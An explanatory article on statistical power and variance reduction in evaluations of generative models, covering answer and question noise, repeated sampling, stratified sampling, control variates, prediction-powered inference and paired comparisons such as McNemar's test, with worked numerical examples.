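# Variance reduction and statistical power in evaluations of generative models

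## Why the same model gets different scores

An evaluation of a generative model is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring each answer. Developers use evaluations to compare models, and safety teams use them to judge whether a model is dangerous or whether a safeguard works. Most of these judgements depend on differences between scores. But scores also vary by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt and because the evaluator could have picked other questions. Variance reduction techniques make this random variation smaller. Statistical power is the probability that an evaluation detects a real effect of a given size.

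Suppose two copies of a language model, with the same weights and settings, each answer the same 100 questions once. The first gets 47 right and the second gets 54. Because the copies are identical, the seven-point gap is due to chance.

These numbers are invented, but similar gaps occur in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents (models plus the programs that let them use tools) on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues with automated tests to check each fix. They ran each of twelve agent configurations on the full benchmark ten times. One agent, with the same settings each time, solved 28.8% of the tasks on its worst run and 32.4% on its best. Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the worst and best runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer reports a gain of two or three points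 after a single run, the gain may therefore be due entirely to chance.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes the next logits from the longer text.

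Temperature is a setting, T, that divides every logit before the softmax step. The probability of token i, with logit y_i, is

p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_k exp(y_k / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose one token's logit exceeds another's by exactly 1. At a temperature of 1 the first token is about 2.7 times as likely as the second. At 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at 2 only 1.6 times. Low temperatures thus concentrate the draws on the favourites and high temperatures spread them out. The example in Mistral's *Temperature*, a documentation page from the French AI developer, is a request for the best mythical creature in one word. At temperature zero the answer is always "Dragon". At 0.2 the model sometimes begins with "Un", presumably on the way to "Unicorn".

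An early difference between two runs can grow over a long answer, because the model computes each token from all the text before it. A one-word answer is too short for this to happen. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same software task often diverge within the first few per cent of their tokens and then end up with different repair strategies.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, but some variation remains because of the hardware and how providers batch requests. Evaluators also cannot always choose the temperature. Pozo Ramos reports in *temperature*, a Real Python reference entry, that Anthropic's interface accepts only a temperature of 1.0 for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5,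 a model from October 2026.

### What a score estimates

A model at given settings has some probability of answering each question correctly. The evaluator wants to know the average of that probability over the questions, and the 47% and the 54% are two estimates of it. Changing the settings can change this average. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero on the same tasks. Those scores measure two different quantities, so repeating the runs would not make them agree.

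Score each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. The mean for the first copy is then 0.47. The variance is the average squared distance of the individual scores from their mean, and for scores of 0 and 1 it equals the mean times one minus the mean, here 0.47 × 0.53, or about 0.25. The average of many scores varies far less than a single score does. Its typical distance from the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give is the standard error:

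standard error = √(variance / number of questions) = √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05

The first copy's score is 47%, with a standard error of five points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which gives roughly 37% to 57% for the first copy and 44% to 64% for the second. If an evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, with new questions and new answers, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true average. If the true average is 50%, both intervals here contain it, though neither score equals it. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which averages of many independent scores approximately follow. With 100 questions, the approximation is good except in the extreme tails, according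 to Wang (2025) in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

### Question noise and answer noise

The standard error of five points mixes two sources of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates them by writing the score on a question as

s = x + ε

where x is the model's average score on that question over endless attempts and ε is the chance departure on this particular attempt. Some questions are easier than others, so x varies from question to question. The law of total variance, a standard theorem of probability, then gives

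Var(s) = Var(x) + E[Var(ε)]

with E for the average over questions. The first term on the right is question noise, the variation that arises because the evaluator drew these questions and not others like them. The second is answer noise, the variation that arises because the model answers the same question differently on different attempts. Other names are in use for both: Wang writes of data noise and prediction noise, and Miller of the variance of the conditional mean and the mean conditional variance.

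Miller applies the formula to a simple case where scores are 0 or 1 and a question's success probability x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so question noise is 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12. The variance of a single answer is x(1 − x), and averaging this over all questions gives answer noise of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The two add up to 1/4, which matches the variance of 0.25 in the example, and answer noise makes up two thirds of it.

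With 100 questions, question noise alone gives a standard error of 2.9 points, and answer noise alone gives 4.1. Their variances add, so the combined standard error is 5.0 points rather than the 7.0 that adding the two standard errors would give.

The split is not always two to one. A model that either always solves a question or never does has no answer noise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to this in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast AI agents operate a computer. It attempted the same 50 tasks five times, solving 42 every time, two four times, and six never. By those counts, answer noise makes up less than a tenth of the variance. The split can also differ between two tests with the same average score. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two tasks from a reasoning benchmark, and a group of models averaged about 83%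 on each. The models were more consistent on any given question about reading small tables than on one about logical fallacies, but the table questions differed more from one another.

An evaluator who collects one answer per question cannot tell whether a wrong answer comes from a question the model never solves or from an unlucky attempt at one it usually solves. The evaluator can distinguish the two only by having the model attempt the same question again several times.

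### These questions, or questions like them

Question noise matters only if the evaluator wants to know how a model would do on questions outside the test. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose full list of questions is public. A learner who can answer everything on the list will pass, regardless of how they would do on other questions. An evaluator who likewise cares only about a fixed set of questions can ignore question noise, which lowers the standard error in the running example from 5.0 points to 4.1.

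Most evaluators want to generalize beyond the questions in the benchmark. A benchmark of 100 biology questions matters because it represents biology questions in general, and someone trying to misuse a model will ask their own questions. Miller's whole analysis therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a large, unseen population of possible questions. Both kinds of noise then count, and the figure is 5.0.

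NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, suits generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

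The two targets are easy to confuse because repeating a test reveals only answer noise. Wang imagines two models that each give the same answers every time. On a test of 100 true-or-false questions, the first always gets 50 right and the second 52. But a new set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about five, so the two-point lead is almost no evidence of which model is better at such questions. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's score on the 50 computer tasks varies by only about one point from pass to pass, but as an estimate for computer tasks in general it has a standard error of nearly five points.

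Few benchmarks are random samples of anything, which is a weakness in the population view. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone to choose their questions. Many took at least some questions from whatever datasets were at hand. A standard error accounts for chance variation from random sampling, but not for a collection that leans towards one sort of question, and adding more questions from the same collection would not correct this.

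### Significance, error and power

Someone who saw the seven-point gap between the two copies without knowing they were identical would ask whether the second is really better. A significance test assumes there is no difference and calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

Both copies answered the same questions and, being identical, have the same chance of success on each, so question noise cancels out of the difference between their scores. Both scores still contain answer noise, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 4.1, or about 5.8 points. A seven-point gap is 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, which here requires a gap of more than 11 points.

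If the evaluator repeated this comparison of identical copies many times, about one comparison in twenty would still produce a significant gap under this convention. A significant result when there is no real difference is called a false positive.

Now suppose that extra training had raised the second copy's average chance of success by five points, and that the noise stayed about the same. The test would still require a gap of more than 11 points, which the second copy would achieve only about 14% of the time. That 14% is the test's power against a five-point effect. In the other 86% of cases, the evaluator would miss a real improvement, which is a false negative. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80% and use formulas to plan how large a test must be to reach it.

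A null result is a result without a significant effect. The term also covers a test in which the behaviour the evaluator was looking for never appeared. The scores of 47 and 54 are a correct null result, since the copies are identical. But a model with five points of real improvement could easily have produced the same two scores. The null result would then be spurious, because the test was too weak to detect the improvement. An evaluator cannot tell from the scores alone which of the two cases has occurred.

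### Error bars in AI evaluation

These statistical methods are not new, and researchers had already urged the field to use them. Wang cites earlier work including a 2018 guide to significance testing in natural language processing by Dror and colleagues, and a 2020 paper by Card and colleagues, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. But when Miller, who works at Anthropic, reviewed common practice in November 2024, researchers still usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. The exceptions Miller names are Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers, and Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, which gave simple confidence intervals. The Llama 3 intervals were probably too narrow on some tests and too wide on others.

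Miller's article treated an evaluation as an experiment and restated textbook formulas in a form that evaluators could apply directly. Some of its advice was simple, such as printing the number of questions next to every score and the standard error in parentheses beneath it.

A review by Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The finding is often repeated, including in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026), as only 16% having run any statistical test, but the share that ran one may be lower. The articles come from six leading conferences and none is later than 2024, so the figure mostly describes the field before Miller's advice could have had any effect. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

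By 2026 error bars had become more common in developers' announcements, but they are easy to misread. Arawjo found that almost all the bars extended one standard error to each side and often weren't labelled as such. A bar of that length has about a 68% chance of covering the true value, though many readers assume it is almost certain to. The one clear exception Arawjo found was METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete and plots its results with labelled 95% intervals.

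*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends making several attempts at each question and reporting a standard error or interval with every result. The network is a group of government evaluators that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a wider audit of 50,461 published results, found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic details another evaluator would need to reproduce them. The audit covered documentation in general and did not count error bars, but without a record of the settings, an outsider cannot repeat a test to find out how much its score varies by chance.

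## Reducing the noise in one model's score

With 100 questions and one answer to each, the scores in the earlier example had a standard error of five points. Adding questions would reduce this error, but good questions are often expensive to write. Evaluators can also collect several answers to each existing question, or use cheap information about answers that no expert has graded. These methods reduce different parts of the noise, so the best choice depends on which part is large and what each measurement costs.

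### Several answers to each question

Suppose the model answers every question K times, and the evaluator uses the average of the K answers as the score on that question. Lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel, and the answer noise falls to 1/K of its original size. Question noise stays the same, because the questions are the same each time. With n questions, the variance of the overall score is

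variance = (question noise + answer noise / K) / n

In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, question noise is 1/12 and answer noise is 1/6. The variance with K answers per question is then (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one. Two answers remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number removes more than two thirds. For 100 questions, the standard error falls from 5.0 points with one answer to 4.1 with two and 3.5 with four, but never below 2.9.

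The evaluator should calculate the standard error from the 100 question averages. Treating the 400 answers as if they came from 400 separate questions would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too small because the four answers to each question share its difficulty.

Two answers per question are enough to estimate both the answer noise and the question noise. In Miller's example, the model gets both answers right on about a third of the questions, both wrong on another third, and one of each on the rest. The estimated answer variance is 1/2 for a question with one right and one wrong answer and zero for the others, so the average is 1/6, which is the correct value. The question averages are 1, 1/2 and 0 in equal proportions, so their variance is also 1/6. This is twice the true question noise, because an average of two answers still contains half of the answer noise. Subtracting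 that half, 1/12, from 1/6 gives the correct value of 1/12.

The subtraction matters most when question noise is small. Wang tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without the subtraction, estimates of the question noise in a comparison of two models had a typical error of about 70%, and using more problems did not fix this.

### How much repeats help in practice

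The benefit of repeats depends on the ratio of answer noise to question noise. That ratio is 2 in Miller's example, but it can be much lower on real benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this ratio for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, and the site's tests checked whether each program was correct.

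For the median model, the ratio was only 0.34. Repeats could narrow its confidence interval by at most 14%, and that of the most variable model by at most 23%, compared with 42% in Miller's example. On about 80% of problems, models succeeded on all five attempts or on none, so there was little noise for repeats to average out.

These limits apply to one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Answers vary more at higher temperatures, and a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have more answer noise. Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds question noise when comparing two models at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, so repeats help more at those temperatures.

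Repeats also help more when an evaluator cares only about a fixed set of questions. There is then no question noise, so enough repeats can make the standard error as small as desired. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied such a case using LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They wanted to estimate the average result of 4,400 planned runs, five on each of 880 tasks, from only 1,100 of them. They used one randomly chosen run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks.

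If a model always gets the same result on a given task, one run per task gives the exact average. But an evaluator with only one run per task cannot know that the results would repeat, so a valid interval has to stay wide. The fewer second runs that disagree with the first, the narrower the interval can be. Compared with picking 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, this design gave narrower 95% intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals describe performance on those 880 tasks and do not account for the choice of tasks.

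### Dividing a budget between questions and repeats

An evaluator who wants to generalize has to choose between more questions and more answers per question. Let c_q be the cost of adding a question and c_a the cost of generating and grading one answer. A test with n questions and K answers to each costs n(c_q + K c_a). With a fixed budget B, the evaluator can afford n = B / (c_q + K c_a) questions. Writing Q for question noise and A for answer noise, the variance of the score becomes

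variance = (Q + A/K) × (c_q + K c_a) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on K. One is Q c_a K, which grows with K because repeats leave less money for questions. The other is A c_q / K, which shrinks with K because each question gives a more precise result. The product of these two terms is the same for every K, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

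best K = √[(c_q × A) / (c_a × Q)]

If a question costs eight times as much as an answer, and the noise matches Miller's example, the best K is √(8 × 2) = 4. The table shows what a budget equal to the cost of 1,200 answers would buy at these prices.

| Answers per question | Questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 120 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 75 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 50 | 4.3 |

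A rough estimate of the best K is enough, because using half or twice that many answers per question raises the standard error by only about 5%.

If new questions cost nothing, as they do for anyone running only part of a large existing benchmark, the formula gives K = 0, so the best choice is the minimum of one answer per question. For example, one answer to each of 400 questions gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while four answers to each of 100 questions give 3.5.

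*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that repeating questions before using all the available ones can increase error. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as allocating each further call where a small pilot indicated it would help most. That meant using all the available questions before varying the wording of the prompts. With one wording and one call per question, the error stopped falling when the questions ran out.

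For the LeetCode problems, Zhou, Wen and colleagues calculated that five runs per problem would be the best choice only if a new problem cost as much as roughly 73 to 88 answers. That is plausible when an expert must write and check each problem. They recommend estimating the two kinds of noise in a pilot with two or three runs per problem, and then deciding whether more runs are worthwhile.

The number of repeats can also differ between questions. A question that the model always gets right needs no repeats, while one it gets right half the time has the most answer noise. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for evaluations based on a theory of capability, applies a rule from survey statistics called Neyman allocation. The evaluator collects a few answers to every question, estimates the standard deviation for each question, and divides the remaining answers among the questions in proportion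 to these estimates. A question with a 50% success rate would get five answers for every three given to one with a 90% success rate.

How much this reduces answer noise depends on the benchmark. In Miller's example, even perfect knowledge of the standard deviations would reduce it by only about 7% compared with an equal split. If the model solved some questions every time and others never, with these making up 80% of the benchmark, and solved the rest half the time, the reduction would be 80%. But answer noise would then be a small part of the total noise, so the overall score would be only slightly more precise. Short pilots are also risky because a question that the model happens to answer correctly twice has an estimated standard deviation of zero and would get no more answers, even if the model often fails it.

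The same idea works for graders. An LLM judge, which is a language model that grades answers, can give the same answer a different score when asked again. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, directed repeated queries to the answers whose scores varied most. On two datasets, the largest error in any answer's average score was smaller than with the same number of queries split equally.

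### Using exact probabilities

The evaluator can remove answer noise from some questions without repeating them. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the softmax step assigns a probability to every letter, and the evaluator can use the correct letter's probability as the score. A probability of 0.62 gives a score of 0.62, which is the average that endless sampling would approach. In Miller's example, this removes two thirds of the variance.

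Scoring a model by the probability it gives to the correct letter works only when the model answers immediately. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that probability depends on the reasoning, which would differ on another attempt. The evaluator would have to average over every possible line of reasoning, which is not feasible. The same problem rules out the method for agents that take many steps. The evaluator also needs access to the probabilities, which some developers do not provide. In these cases, Miller recommends repeated sampling.

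### Why not lower the temperature?

Setting the temperature to zero also removes most answer noise, without extra computation. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. One reason is that reducing the variance among answers to the same question can increase the variance between questions.

Suppose a model answers a set of true-or-false questions, and its chance of answering correctly at a temperature of 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below. This removes the answer noise but raises the question noise from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as with one answer per question at a temperature of 1. The evaluator can also no longer reduce the variance by repeating questions.

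Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests reasoning about short computer programs. In comparisons between models, answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but their total was about the same at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. Suppose the chances of success in Miller's true-or-false test are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The average score at a temperature of 1 is then 2/3. Three quarters of the questions have a chance of success above one half, so at temperature zero the score rises to 3/4, a gain of about eight points with no change to the model. The direction of the change is hard to predict. The coding agent in the previous section scored 11 points lower at temperature zero than at 1.0. Taking a majority vote over several answers has the same drawback, because it measures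 the model's success with voting rather than its average success on one attempt.

### Stratified sampling

Repeating questions and using exact probabilities do not reduce question noise. If the evaluator samples questions from a large pool, knowing something about the whole pool can reduce it.

Suppose an evaluator uses an older model's results to split a pool of 10,000 questions into an easy half and a hard half. The new model gets 80% of the easy questions right and 20% of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. A random sample of 100 might include 56 easy questions, which would push the score up. In stratified sampling, the evaluator instead draws separately from each group, or stratum, taking 50 questions from each in this case. The mix of easy and hard questions is then fixed, so it no longer adds variance to the score.

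With groups of fixed size, the overall estimate is the average of the group scores, weighted by each group's share of the pool. If the sample has the same shares, its variance is

variance = (average variance within the groups) / n

In this example the variance within each group is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the whole pool. The standard error falls from 5.0 to 4.0 points, and a simple random sample would need about 156 questions to reach the same precision. The gain depends on how much the model's accuracy differs between the groups. If the model got 55% of one half right and 45% of the other, the variance would fall by only 1%.

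If the groups are very fine, the evaluator may draw only one question from some of them. Cheng and colleagues point out that a single observation gives little evidence about the variation within a group, so the evaluator needs at least two from each group to estimate the standard error directly. Neyman allocation applies here as well, so the evaluator draws more questions from large groups and from groups where scores vary widely.

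### Correcting a cheap grader with a few human grades

A control variate is a second measurement that is easier to collect than the main one, tends to rise and fall with it, and has an average that the evaluator knows much more precisely. The evaluator uses it after choosing the sample, whereas stratification uses easily collected information during that choice.

Suppose a model has written 10,000 answers to biology questions. Experts have time to grade only 100 of them, chosen at random, but an automated grader can assess them all. The experts judge 60 of the 100 answers to be accurate. The automated grader passes 70 of the same 100, but only 66% of the full 10,000. The experts' sample was therefore probably a little better than average, and the evaluator should adjust the 60% downwards. The formula is

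estimate = H − α × (G_sample − G_all)

where H is the average human grade, G_sample is the average automated grade on the same answers, G_all is the average automated grade on all answers, and α sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.5, the estimate is 60 − 0.5 × (70 − 66) = 58%.

The automated grader in this example is ten points more lenient than the experts. This leniency cancels out because the formula uses only the difference between two averages from the same grader. For any fixed α, the estimate is correct on average.

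The value of α that gives the smallest variance is the covariance between human and automated grades, divided by the variance of the automated grades. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, set out the result:

smallest variance = (1 − ρ²) × variance from human grades alone

where ρ is the correlation between the human and automated grades. Equivalently, the evaluator needs a fraction ρ² fewer human grades for the same precision. If 0.5 is the best α in the biology example, the correlation is about 0.47. The standard error falls from 4.9 points to 4.3, as if the experts had graded 128 answers instead of 100.

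The fraction by which the number of human grades falls equals the square of the correlation between the two graders, so the reduction is small unless they agree closely. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of human grades needed by 9%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25%. Halving the number of human grades requires a correlation of about 0.71.

The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the average automated grade almost exactly. If the automated grader assesses only the 100 answers that the experts saw, the two automated averages are identical and the adjustment is zero. With L expert-graded answers and U others graded only automatically, the saving is ρ² × U / (L + U), so the automated grader should assess far more answers than the experts do.

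Prediction-powered inference approaches the same problem from the other direction. It starts with the automated grades and uses the human ones to correct them:

estimate = λ × G_rest + average of (human grade − λ × automated grade)

Here G_rest is the average automated grade on the answers that no human graded, and the second term is an average over the answers graded by both a human and the automated grader. If λ is 1, the estimate is the automated average plus the average amount by which human grades exceed automated ones. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human grades. For a simple average, this is the control variate formula rearranged, and the best values of α and λ give the same estimate.

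According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and later added a way to tune λ. Most versions assume that earlier grades don't affect which answers humans grade next. That assumption fails if a ranking system uses early votes to decide which models to compare next, and the 2026 paper extends the method to cover this case.

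### Measured savings

These methods have long been available for language evaluation, but the savings have often been small. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined human judgements with automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts overlapping words between an answer and a reference text. This reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13% on summaries and answers to questions. They also proved that no other unbiased method could do better in the worst case with the same measurements.

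Part of the problem was that ROUGE is a poor guide to quality: for one question-answering system, its correlation with human judgement was 0.31. The other part was that people disagree about the same text. Even a perfect automatic measure cannot predict one particular person's judgement, just as knowing a model's success rate does not predict its next answer. Chaganty and colleagues write γ for the ratio of this human noise to the real variation in quality, and let ρ be the correlation with the average judgement of many people. The fraction of human grades saved is then

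saving = ρ² / (1 + γ)

For ratings of the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.0, which halves the saving from any automatic measure. Better instructions to the graders can therefore help as much as a better automatic measure. Asking graders to edit a summary until it was good, and counting the edits, produced a third as much grader noise as asking for a rating, but cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15.

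Language models are better graders than ROUGE, but they have reduced the number of human judgments needed only modestly more. Zhou, Song and Zanette used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. Four automated graders, used without modification, reduced the number of votes needed by 8% to 12%. GPT-4 did no better than a much smaller model trained to predict human preferences. On MT Bench, a smaller set of human comparisons, the reduction was 6% to 12%.

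Zhou, Song and Zanette further trained one of the small graders on existing votes about other models, which raised the average saving in votes from 8.3% to 24.8% on Chatbot Arena and from 7.5% to 12.6% on MT Bench. This training used no votes about the model under test, so the grader could save votes on new models. But if the number of votes stays the same, even the 24.8% saving narrows a confidence interval by only about 13%.

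A grader can agree with people most of the time and still save very few human votes. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge comparisons between chatbots. The model agreed with the human vote 68% of the time, but the correlation for the quantity of interest was only 0.18. By the ρ² rule, using the model would save about 3% of the human votes.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the automated judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still. This limit does not apply when the judge is clearly better than the model, but for a new leading model there may be no such judge.

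Relying on an automated grader alone is unsafe, even when combining it with human grades saves little annotation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this on machine translation, where they could compare each estimate with human scores for the full dataset. The nominal 95% intervals from a language-model grader alone were very narrow and contained the true difference between two translation systems only about 30% of the time. More automated grades would have narrowed these intervals without correcting the grader's bias. Prediction-powered inference with the same grader gave intervals that contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human grades alone.

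On two of the translation datasets, the best automatic measures reduced the number of human grades needed by about 13–16%. BLEU, an older measure based on matching words, reduced it by about 1%. These figures are for differences between systems, which automatic measures track less well than the quality of a single system. For translations from English to German, the average correlation was 0.23 for differences and 0.33 for single systems, so the reduction could be larger when estimating one system's score.

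The correction becomes unreliable with very few human grades, because the evaluator has to estimate λ and the variance from them. In simulations with 20 human grades and no real difference between the systems, Gao and colleagues found that the standard test gave false positives up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the differences, kept the rate close to 5% but had somewhat less power, especially with few human grades.

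## Comparing two models on the same questions

The methods so far make one model's score more precise. But evaluators usually want to know whether one model is better than another, and they usually give both models the same questions. They can then subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and analyse the differences. This paired design often gives the same precision as an unpaired analysis of twice as many questions.

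Let A and B be the two models' scores on a question. The average of the differences A − B equals the difference between the two averages, so pairing does not change the size of the gap. It changes the standard error, which depends on the variance of the differences:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If a and b are the amounts by which the two models' scores on a question differ from their averages, the difference between the scores departs from its own average by a − b. The square of this is a² + b² − 2ab, and averaging it over the questions gives the variance of the difference, Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same questions. An unpaired analysis leaves it out, as if the models had been tested on separate sets of questions.

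If the questions in a test happen to be harder than usual, both models' scores fall, but the gap between them hardly changes. The unpaired formula counts this shared variation in difficulty twice, once for each model, whereas subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes it. The only question noise left comes from questions that suit one model better than the other.

Answer noise does not cancel, because a lucky answer from one model makes a lucky answer from the other no more likely (unless the evaluator gives both models the same random draws as well as the same questions). The variance of the difference is therefore

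Var(A − B) = Var(x_A − x_B) + answer noise of A + answer noise of B

where x_A and x_B are the two models' long-run average scores on a question.

Miller considers two models scored by exact probabilities, so there is no answer noise. Each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correlation between the models' scores is 0.5. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12, so the unpaired variance of the difference is 1/6. The covariance is 1/24, and pairing subtracts twice that, which halves the variance to 1/12. (Miller's article gives 1/9 and a reduction of a third, which does not follow from its formula.) If each model instead gives one sampled answer per question, the unpaired variance is 1/2 and pairing only reduces it to 5/12, because most of the noise is now answer noise.

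### A worked example

Suppose two models each answer the same 500 questions once, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 310 | 65 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 85 |

Model A gets 375 right, or 75%, and model B gets 350, or 70%. An unpaired analysis uses only these two percentages:

variance = 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.3975

standard error = √(0.3975 / 500) = 0.0282

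z = 0.05 / 0.0282 = 1.77

The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, and it has to reach 1.96 for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. Here the p-value is about 0.08, so the five-point gap is not significant.

For the paired analysis, the difference A − B is +1 on 65 questions, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 395. The average squared difference is 105/500 = 0.21, and subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance:

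variance = 0.21 − 0.05² = 0.2075

standard error = √(0.2075 / 500) = 0.0204

z = 0.05 / 0.0204 = 2.45

Pairing lowers the p-value to about 0.014, entirely because of the covariance between the two models' scores. The models are both right on 62% of the questions, compared with the 52.5% expected if their successes were unrelated, so the covariance is 0.095. Subtracting twice the covariance reduces the variance of the per-question difference in scores from 0.3975 to 0.2075. An unpaired analysis would need about 958 questions to reach the same standard error.

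McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, reaches nearly the same result from the disagreements alone. If the models were equally good, each of the 105 questions on which they disagree would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √105, so

z = (65 − 40) / √105 = 2.44

The 395 questions on which the models agree affect the size of A's lead but not z. If the models also agreed on 4,500 more questions, z would still be 2.44, but A's lead would shrink from five points to half a point.

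Some evaluators add a continuity correction to account for the counts being whole numbers. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares 19 models on pairs of sentences, subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts. In the example, this lowers z to 2.34. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated five versions of the paired test with 500 questions. All had false positive rates within about one percentage point of 5%, but the corrected version and an exact version based on coin-toss probabilities had less power, typically 76% instead of 79%.

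The choice between the standard and exact McNemar tests rarely matters unless the p-value is near the significance threshold. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, two open models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The p-value was 0.049 with the standard test and 0.054 with the exact one.

### How much noise remains between real models

The benefit of pairing depends on how similar the models are and how much of the noise is answer noise. Wang measured both by applying the paired analysis to every pair of models on each of many benchmarks, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Some benchmarks had only one answer per question, so Wang could measure only their total noise. For MATH500, Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model and could separate question noise from answer noise.

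Models with similar overall accuracy tended to succeed on the same questions, so pairing removed much of the question noise. Answer noise was then usually larger than the question noise that remained. On MATH500, the standard error from answer noise was about twice that from question noise. At that ratio, collecting four answers per question instead of one would reduce the standard error of the difference between the models by 37%.

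This helps explain why repeats can be more useful in a comparison than in a single model's score. On the LeetCode problems, most of the variance in a single model's score came from differences in difficulty, which repeats don't reduce. Pairing removes the part of those differences that the two models share, so answer noise makes up a larger fraction of the remaining variance.

The two methods work best together. Wang illustrates this with models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. "Averaging" here means using enough answers per problem to remove most of the answer noise.

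| Analysis | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either method alone reduces the required gap by a third, and combining them reduces it by a factor of three to six. An unpaired test with one answer per problem would need 9 to 36 times as many problems to detect a gap as small.

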